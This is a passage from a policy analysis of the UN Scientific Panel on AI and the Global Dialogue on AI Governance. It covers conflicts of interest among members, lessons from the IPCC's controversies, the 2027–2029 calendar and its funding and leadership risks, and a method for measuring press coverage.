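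Some commercial links had been public since February. *UN unveils independent panel on AI*, a report on the nominations in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, listed Barral's post at Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse's as a principal research scientist at Microsoft. Google is an investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI. A panel on frontier AI would struggle to avoid such links entirely, because much of the expertise is in the companies or in institutes that depend on a few funders.

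To address this, the resolution that created the Panel requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but it gives much less detail about what happens after they do. At the IPCC and the biodiversity panel, governments set the policy on conflicts of interest, as Oweke notes for the Council on Foreign Relations, while the AI Panel writes its own. In July, Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* had already criticised the first report for not explaining how the Panel discloses and manages its members' interests or its donors' influence, and argued that naming donors does not amount to managing that influence. The report named the donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but did not state how much they gave.

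The September press release, published before the investigation, gives a partial answer. It states that the UN secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval." This covers independence from the UN, but Ahmed's charge concerned money from elsewhere, which the release does not address.

The argument continued in smaller outlets. In October, Tucker and colleagues listed the Panel's "structural opacity" as the last of four complaints. In November, Kahl (2026) examined Bengio's roles in Britain in *One Expert, Many Seats*, a post on a personal blog. In April 2025, the British government had given notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the institute Bengio founded, citing his position as chair of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a research program that funds a project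 he leads at LawZero, of which he is co-president, according to the Panel's *Panel Members* page. Kahl does not allege wrongdoing, but argues that while each role may have proper rules, nobody has shown who checks how the roles interact.

Critics can raise this kind of suspicion about almost any statement the Panel makes. They could respond to Barral's warning against fear by pointing out that her employer sells AI, and to Bengio's warning about losing control by pointing out that LawZero raises money to make AI safer. These ties don't show whether a statement is true, but they give a government or company that dislikes a finding an easy way to avoid discussing it.

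### What the IPCC lost in 2009 and 2010

The IPCC went through something worse. In November 2009, less than three weeks before the Copenhagen COP, someone put online more than a thousand emails stolen from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, several of whom had written for the IPCC. Several inquiries later cleared the scientists of dishonesty, though some criticized them for a lack of openness. In January 2010, the IPCC admitted that its 2007 report had been wrong to suggest that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. British newspapers also accused its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, of conflicts of interest because he advised banks and other companies. The accounting firm KPMG found no evidence that he had profited personally, and the Sunday Telegraph apologized to him that August.

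In the short run, the affair brought the IPCC more attention, nearly all of it unwelcome. Climate coverage then fell in 2010, but the disappointment of Copenhagen and the financial crisis are at least as likely to have caused that. The press still covered the next full assessment, in 2013 and 2014. In the German newspapers that Lochner and colleagues studied, an IPCC release raised climate coverage by more in 2012–2021 than in the decade before. The content of the coverage may have changed, though. Much of the British and American coverage of the 2013 volume was about how settled the science was. That is what one would expect from reporters who remembered the emails, although the argument was much older.

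The loss of trust is easier to document. Surveys by Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues found that Americans' trust in climate scientists fell after the emails came out, mainly among conservatives and strongly individualistic people. Scientists could still get into the newspapers, but some of the audience, mostly people already inclined to doubt the IPCC, had stopped believing them.

The AI Panel's troubles so far are minor by comparison. It is much less famous, and few editors will run an exposé of a body their readers don't know. But it is more vulnerable in other ways. Thousands of scientists contribute to an IPCC assessment, so a charge against one scientist, or even the chair, doesn't affect most of the work. The AI Panel has only 40 members, and two of them do most of the talking. It also publishes quickly, and the glacier error shows how much harm one wrong number can do once journalists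 are looking for mistakes.

Both disputes broke when the press was already gathered. The emails appeared just before a COP, and the Byline Times investigation came out during leaders' week, when the UN was promoting the Panel's findings. The dates of such events are public, so critics can plan around them as easily as campaigners can.

In August 2010, more than twenty years after the IPCC was founded, an outside review found that it had no conflict-of-interest policy. Governments adopted one in May 2011. The AI Panel could move faster, since no plenary has to approve its rules. If it published each member's interests and its rules for when someone should step back from a chapter, reporters at the next launch would have less reason to ask who pays its members.

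## 2027 to 2029: the dates ahead and what could weaken or end the cycle

The only date the UN has fixed for the cycle after 2026 is 3 and 4 May 2027, when governments meet in New York for the second Dialogue and the Panel's first comprehensive report is due. This time governments have a text to agree on, which could give reporters more to cover than they had in Geneva. But the process has no budget of its own, and its best-known supporter is leaving the UN. A review of the Global Digital Compact could also change or end the Panel and the Dialogue before newsrooms get used to covering them.

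### The calendar

| Date | Event | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | A new UN secretary-general takes office | The Security Council had not agreed on anyone by early December 2026 |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Dialogue, in New York, with the Panel's report | Announced |
| September 2027 | Review of the Global Digital Compact | Probable month |
| 2028 | Third Dialogue, in Geneva if the cities keep alternating | No date or host event |
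| 11 February 2029 | The terms of all 40 Panel members end | Three years after their appointment |
| 2029 | Fourth Dialogue, in New York | No date or host event |

Sources disagree about when the review will take place. New York University's Center on International Cooperation gives September 2027, while Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, expects it between October 2027 and August 2028. The United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13* specifies only the General Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027 and lasts a year. A review during the week in September when national leaders gather at the UN would have a large press corps nearby, but it would compete with dozens of other subjects. If the review took place in spring 2028, the organizers of the third Dialogue would have to plan a meeting that governments might still cancel.

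The UN General Assembly's resolution names host events only for 2026 and 2027, and says the Dialogue will "initially" meet beside them. The New York meeting comes ten months after Geneva, and if the Dialogue returned to AI for Good in July 2028, the next gap would be fourteen months. Editors know to expect a COP near the end of each year, but a meeting that moves between May and July is harder to remember. The Panel would also have to keep changing its writing schedule to match. Governments could easily fix this by choosing one month for both cities.

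### What the new co-chairs must produce

The president of the General Assembly appointed the two co-chairs on 16 October 2026. According to the United Nations, they are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea, their countries' ambassadors to the UN. Their predecessors only had to run a meeting and summarize it, but Williams and Cha must also consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. Those understandings will be used in the Compact review.

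In February 2026, Cha co-hosted a meeting of diplomats, officials and experts in New York. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarizes the meeting without attributing remarks to individuals, so it doesn't show what Cha himself wants. Participants agreed that the Dialogue's agenda should be selective, and linked the Dialogue's credibility to concrete outcomes, "even if incremental." They also warned against "mandate drift," an objection that governments could raise to almost any ambitious proposal.

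Governments may not settle the text in May. The resolution sets no deadline except that the result must inform the review. Oweke expects the summaries of both the Geneva and New York meetings to feed into the consultations, which suggests that governments could still be talking in the summer. In that case, reporters in New York would hear ministers give speeches about a text that diplomats would finish later in committee. The Geneva meeting had the same weakness, since its only product appeared nine weeks after the delegates left.

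*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) suggests one remedy. It proposed six outcomes for the first two Dialogues, to be annexed to a single negotiated roadmap. Governments would revise a "zero draft" after regional consultations and send the result to the General Assembly. The Geneva meeting didn't adopt the roadmap, so there is probably too little time left to do all this. But Williams and Cha could use the same procedure for a much shorter text. If they published a draft in April with the disputed words in brackets and held the last session on 4 May, reporters could read the draft beforehand and would have an outcome to wait for.

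### Would a text bring reporters?

A text that governments could refuse to endorse would probably attract more press coverage. Michael Kratsios's remarks in New Delhi probably made headlines partly because leaders there were about to issue a joint statement. The COPs also raise coverage of climate change more than IPCC releases do, though having a text is only one of many differences between them.

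"Common understandings on priority areas" are a weak version of this, though. A list of priorities gives governments topics to discuss but doesn't oblige anyone to act, so companies wouldn't have to change their products and ministers wouldn't have to defend it to voters. Even the 2022 biodiversity agreement, which had a specific target, got less attention than a typical climate summit. To get much coverage, the text would need at least one sentence that some government seriously dislikes.

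Suppose one sentence read, "Developers should submit their most advanced systems to independent tests before release." The United States would probably object. At the Security Council in September 2026, Kratsios warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Reporters could explain the dispute in a paragraph, and they would have to mention the dangers of AI to explain what the tests were for.

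That sentence would be hard to keep if governments had to agree by consensus. The resolution doesn't specify whether agreement must be unanimous, but UN diplomats usually try to avoid a vote on this kind of text, which lets a single determined government hold it up. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the difficulty as moving "beyond the lowest common denominator." The likely substitute is a sentence supporting "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. That phrase is already in the 2025 resolution, as the first topic on the Dialogue's agenda, so repeating it would give reporters nothing new to report.

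Consensus would also favor some risks over others. The center says child protection stood out as a theme in Geneva, and few governments would want to oppose it. Maria Ressa told reporters in July that the Panel had discussed a thematic brief on children, according to the United Nations transcript. Sexual deepfakes and harmful chatbots are serious risks, and a strong text on children could get good coverage. But it could leave out loss of control altogether, and readers would not learn from it that the Panel's September brief was about that subject.

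If the United States boycotted the talks, the other governments might find it easier to agree on a sentence about testing. But the text would lack the support of the country where most of the leading developers are based, and reporters would lose the main opponent to write about. They might cover a strong text that the United States opposed, or a bitter failure to agree. A bland text that everyone accepts would probably get the least coverage, and UN procedure makes that result the most likely.

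The co-chairs could reduce this problem by publishing disagreements along with the agreed text. A short annex could list the versions of each disputed sentence that governments proposed and who supported them. Participants at the February meeting recommended that scientific panels make their disagreements explicit, and diplomats could do the same. Some delegations would resist, because vague language protects them from criticism at home. They may also negotiate less openly if they expect every position to be published.

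### Existing resources and voluntary donations

The resolution asks the secretary-general to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates." Camelli and de Mooij note that the UN allocated no new money from its regular budget, so the process relies on donations and on staff who already have other work.

The existing resources are short. On 1 July 2026, just before he introduced the Panel's report, António Guterres explained part of the reason. Many governments pay their dues late or not in full, yet the UN had to return unspent money even when it was unspent only because governments had never paid it. The day before, the Assembly had agreed, on a trial basis, that the UN would return unspent funds only when it has the cash. The change doesn't make any government pay its dues. American funding cuts have also hit the UN hard, according to *UN still hasn't agreed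 on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

A shortage of money is unlikely to cancel the May meeting, which is short and takes place beside another event. It would more likely reduce the translations and thematic briefs that help reporters. The full text of the July report came out in only two of the UN's six official languages, and each further translation costs money or staff time. Machine translation would be cheaper, but the mistranslation that Ressa described in Geneva is a good reason to have someone check it. The thematic briefs are at risk because the resolution requires a yearly report but leaves the briefs to the Panel's judgment. Cutting them would be a poor way to save money, since the September brief got clearer headlines about AI risk than the much longer report did.

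Camelli and de Mooij recommend a light secretariat for the Dialogue that would coordinate the work and keep records, leaving scientific questions to the Panel. This would help with continuity as well as workload, because each Dialogue gets new co-chairs who have to learn the process from scratch. A secretariat could also keep a list of reporters, answer their questions between meetings and prepare translations. It would need a small but dependable budget, which governments could provide at the Compact review, the obvious occasion to do so.

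Donations fill some of the gap for now, but they create another risk. The resolution invites contributions from governments, foundations, financial institutions and the private sector. It doesn't exclude companies that build AI, though it requires contributions to be public. After the Byline Times investigation of the members' ties, one gift from a large AI company could dominate coverage of the next report.

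The Panel could reduce this risk by refusing money from AI developers and publishing the size of every donation. Its first report named donors but not the amounts they gave. Refusing developers' money would leave the Panel with less funding, and it would still be hard to decide whether to accept money from a foundation whose wealth comes from technology shares. Many small contributions from governments would be safer than a few large ones, partly because the Panel could then survive losing any single donor.

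### The loss of Guterres

Guterres has done more than anyone else to publicize the two bodies. He formed the advisory group that proposed the Panel, and he recommended the Panel's members and introduced its first report to the press. Days before leaders' week in September 2026, he named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. Reporters quote a secretary-general partly because of the office, so his successor could also publicize the two bodies, but only by choosing to talk about AI.

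Secretary-General António Guterres's ten years in office end on 31 December 2026, and governments may not have chosen a successor by then. The Security Council has to recommend a candidate to the General Assembly, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate. ABC News reported on 4 December that ten secret straw polls had failed to produce a winner. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, led the tenth with 11 votes in favor and 4 against, but two of the votes against came from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had 8 in favor and 5 against, one of them from a permanent member.

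The UN Charter doesn't say what happens if the Council fails to agree on a successor (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*). Some diplomats think a senior UN official could act as caretaker. A caretaker would have good reasons to avoid controversy and would be much less able to attract news coverage. A long search could also run into the spring, when UN correspondents would otherwise be preparing for the Dialogue.

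Even if the next secretary-general is chosen promptly, they might speak up less about AI than the current one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?* (2026) lists internal reform and severe funding problems among the critical challenges the successor will inherit. Solving them requires American cooperation, which an early dispute with Washington over AI could jeopardize. These pressures don't show what any particular candidate would do, and neither does nationality. Grynspan's country, Costa Rica, helped lead the negotiations that created the Panel, but she would not represent Costa Rica as secretary-general.

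Having several sponsors would protect the cycle best, and they should be easier to find than they were a few years ago. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 statements in the General Debate of September 2026 mentioned AI, while only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. Spain and Costa Rica have already promoted the two bodies, and South Korea has a reason to want its ambassador's meeting to succeed. A few presidents or prime ministers attending in New York would attract more coverage than another message from the secretary-general.

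In September, France showed how much one government can do when it used its month as president of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, chaired by its foreign minister. The Council could also compete with the Dialogue for attention, because it can discuss military AI and its members can adopt binding decisions. If reporters start to think of the Council as the place where the UN deals with dangerous AI, they may see the Dialogue as a meeting about development. But a Council meeting in the same week of May as the Dialogue would help the Dialogue by giving reporters a second reason to cover AI risk in New York.

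### A host event with few reporters

The second Dialogue takes place back-to-back with the twelfth forum on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals, which discusses how technology can help countries meet the UN's development targets for 2030. There seems to be no count of the forum's press coverage, but its subject and format suggest it has little following. It has no robots or product launches, and is likely to interest mainly experts on development policy.

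Meeting in New York without AI for Good could reduce total coverage, because the Dialogue will not benefit from broadcasters who came to film something else. But it might raise the share of coverage that concerns risk, because in Geneva AI for Good gave reporters easier subjects, and some stories hardly mentioned the Dialogue. New York also has a permanent corps of UN correspondents, who don't need a host event to bring them to the building but do need a reason to cover the Dialogue instead of the Security Council that day.

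The Panel could give them that reason by publishing its report on the morning of 3 May, so that its warnings and ministers' reactions appear in the same stories. Delegates would have less time to read the report, but the organizers could send it to them a few days earlier under embargo, as the IPCC does with journalists. The organizers also set the order of the program. Camelli and de Mooij wanted sessions built around a few questions, with short contributions instead of prepared speeches. If the first question were how governments would stop an AI system that its developer could no longer control, reporters could write about AI risk without waiting until the second afternoon.

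For 2028 and later, governments can choose another host event. Leaders' week in September would put presidents and reporters in the same city, but the 2025 launch competed for attention with every other subject before the Assembly. A quieter week with a few prominent speakers might be better, if the organizers can persuade them to come.

### The review and the continuation clause

During the Compact review, the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether to continue both bodies' terms. The resolution sets no expiry date for either body, so the most natural reading is that they would continue if governments decided nothing. According to Oweke, governments could renew both bodies, add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue, start talks on an international legal agreement, or decide that the bodies are ineffective and shut them down.

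Abolition seems unlikely. The Assembly appointed the members by a large majority, and IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20* reports that governments welcomed both bodies in a separate text on the information society. Peters and Hogwood found that areas of American government often stayed busy after their peak decade. It is easier to imagine governments short of money quietly holding the Dialogue every two years or letting the Panel report less often. The word "annual" was already dropped once, between the draft and final versions of the Compact in 2024.

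Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argues that the UN's future role could depend on a procedural decision about the scope of the Compact's review "that almost nobody is watching." He works on digital technology at the UN's university and is mainly worried that poorer countries will lose influence over the rules. That decision could also affect publicity. Before September 2027, two diplomats will lead consultations on how the review should work. If they leave the future of the Panel and the Dialogue to a later committee, reporters may have no public decision to cover.

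To make the choice visible, supporters could ask for a separate vote on whether the yearly cycle continues, or at least for a public debate. A vote would get attention, as one did in February 2026, and would make it harder to weaken the schedule without anyone defending the decision. It would also give opponents a chance to end the cycle that they might not otherwise have had. That risk is probably worth taking if the votes are as secure as they look. Governments can revisit the cycle again in 2028, when they review the Pact for the Future, the wider agreement to which the Compact is attached. IISD reports that the Assembly's president wanted the two reviews linked.

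### Forty terms that end together

All 40 members' terms end on 11 February 2029. The resolution doesn't stagger the terms or specify whether members can serve again. If the 2029 Dialogue takes place in May, a new Panel would have less than three months to write its report. The first members had four months and produced a preliminary version with small errors.

Choosing new members also takes time. After the resolution of August 2025, the UN needed more than five months to invite applications, review candidates and get the Assembly to approve 40 names. To have new members ready when the old terms end, the secretary-general would have to open applications by about August 2028. Another contested vote or a caretaker secretary-general could delay the process, and the Panel might then miss a report for the first time, just as reporters had begun to expect one.

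The review could prevent this by letting half the members serve a fourth year. Those who stayed would know the procedure, and the Panel would keep more of the people reporters know to call. If nothing changes, the Panel could also lose both co-chairs in 2029. Bengio and Ressa were famous before they joined, and much of the 2026 coverage quoted them. Newspapers may be less interested in what their successors say, even if the successors are equally good scientists or writers.

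### A test for May 2027

After the second Dialogue, researchers can compare two rounds of the cycle for the first time. A worked example with invented article counts shows what they could learn.

Suppose a fixed set of newspapers normally publishes 40 articles a day on AI risk, but averages 200 a day from Monday 3 May to Friday 7 May. Coverage that week would be five times the baseline, adding (200 − 40) × 5 = 800 articles. The newspapers would normally publish 40 × 365 = 14,600 articles in a year, so the Dialogue and the report would have raised the annual total by only about 5.5 percent.

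That increase is small, but larger than the effect of a COP in the German newspapers, which was about 3 percent of a year's climate coverage. To raise the annual total by a quarter, the newspapers would have to publish 200 articles a day for about 23 days. A small lasting change could matter more than the peak. If reporters who covered New York stayed interested and the daily average settled at 44 instead of 40, the remaining 238 days of the year would bring 952 extra articles, more than the week of the Dialogue itself. However, it would be much harder to show that the Dialogue had caused them.

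A weaker result might be impossible to detect. If coverage rose from 40 to 60 articles on each of the meeting's two days, the gain would be 40 articles, or less than 0.3 percent of the year's coverage. If the daily count normally varies by 15 in either direction, two days at 60 would be a little unusual but could easily have another cause.

The researcher should also count how many of the extra articles mention the Panel or the Dialogue. In Germany, an IPCC release produced about 1.3 extra climate articles for each extra article about the release. At that ratio, roughly 610 of the 800 extra articles would be about the UN events. If only 100 were, the ratio would be 8 to 1, far above anything in the German study, and an accident or a new model would better explain most of the rise.

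The table applies the four measures of visibility. Its thresholds are rough judgments, and a researcher should settle them, along with the newspapers and search terms, before the meeting.

| Measure | Evidence for a working calendar | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the peak | The busiest day has at least twice the baseline | The busiest day is within the ordinary range |
| Risk's share of AI coverage | The share rises during the week | The share stays the same or falls, even if there are more articles |
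| Duration | Coverage stays above the baseline for two weeks, as after an IPCC release | Coverage is back to the baseline by the weekend |
| Recurrence | The rise is at least as large as in July 2026, relative to each year's baseline | The rise is clearly smaller, despite a fuller report |

Checking whether the rise in coverage recurs requires a figure for July 2026, which nobody seems to have published. Someone could still produce it from newspaper archives before May. The baselines may differ a lot because AI danger became a much bigger subject in September, and the same number of extra articles is a smaller percentage rise when the baseline is higher. The researcher should therefore report the number of extra articles as well as the percentage.

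A good result in May would leave some doubt about its cause, since the report is fuller and governments have a text to discuss. A bad result would be discouraging but not conclusive, since IPCC releases had no detectable effect on German coverage for about a decade. The AI Panel may not get that long, because the review could begin only four months after the New York meeting, when governments will have two rounds of the cycle to judge.
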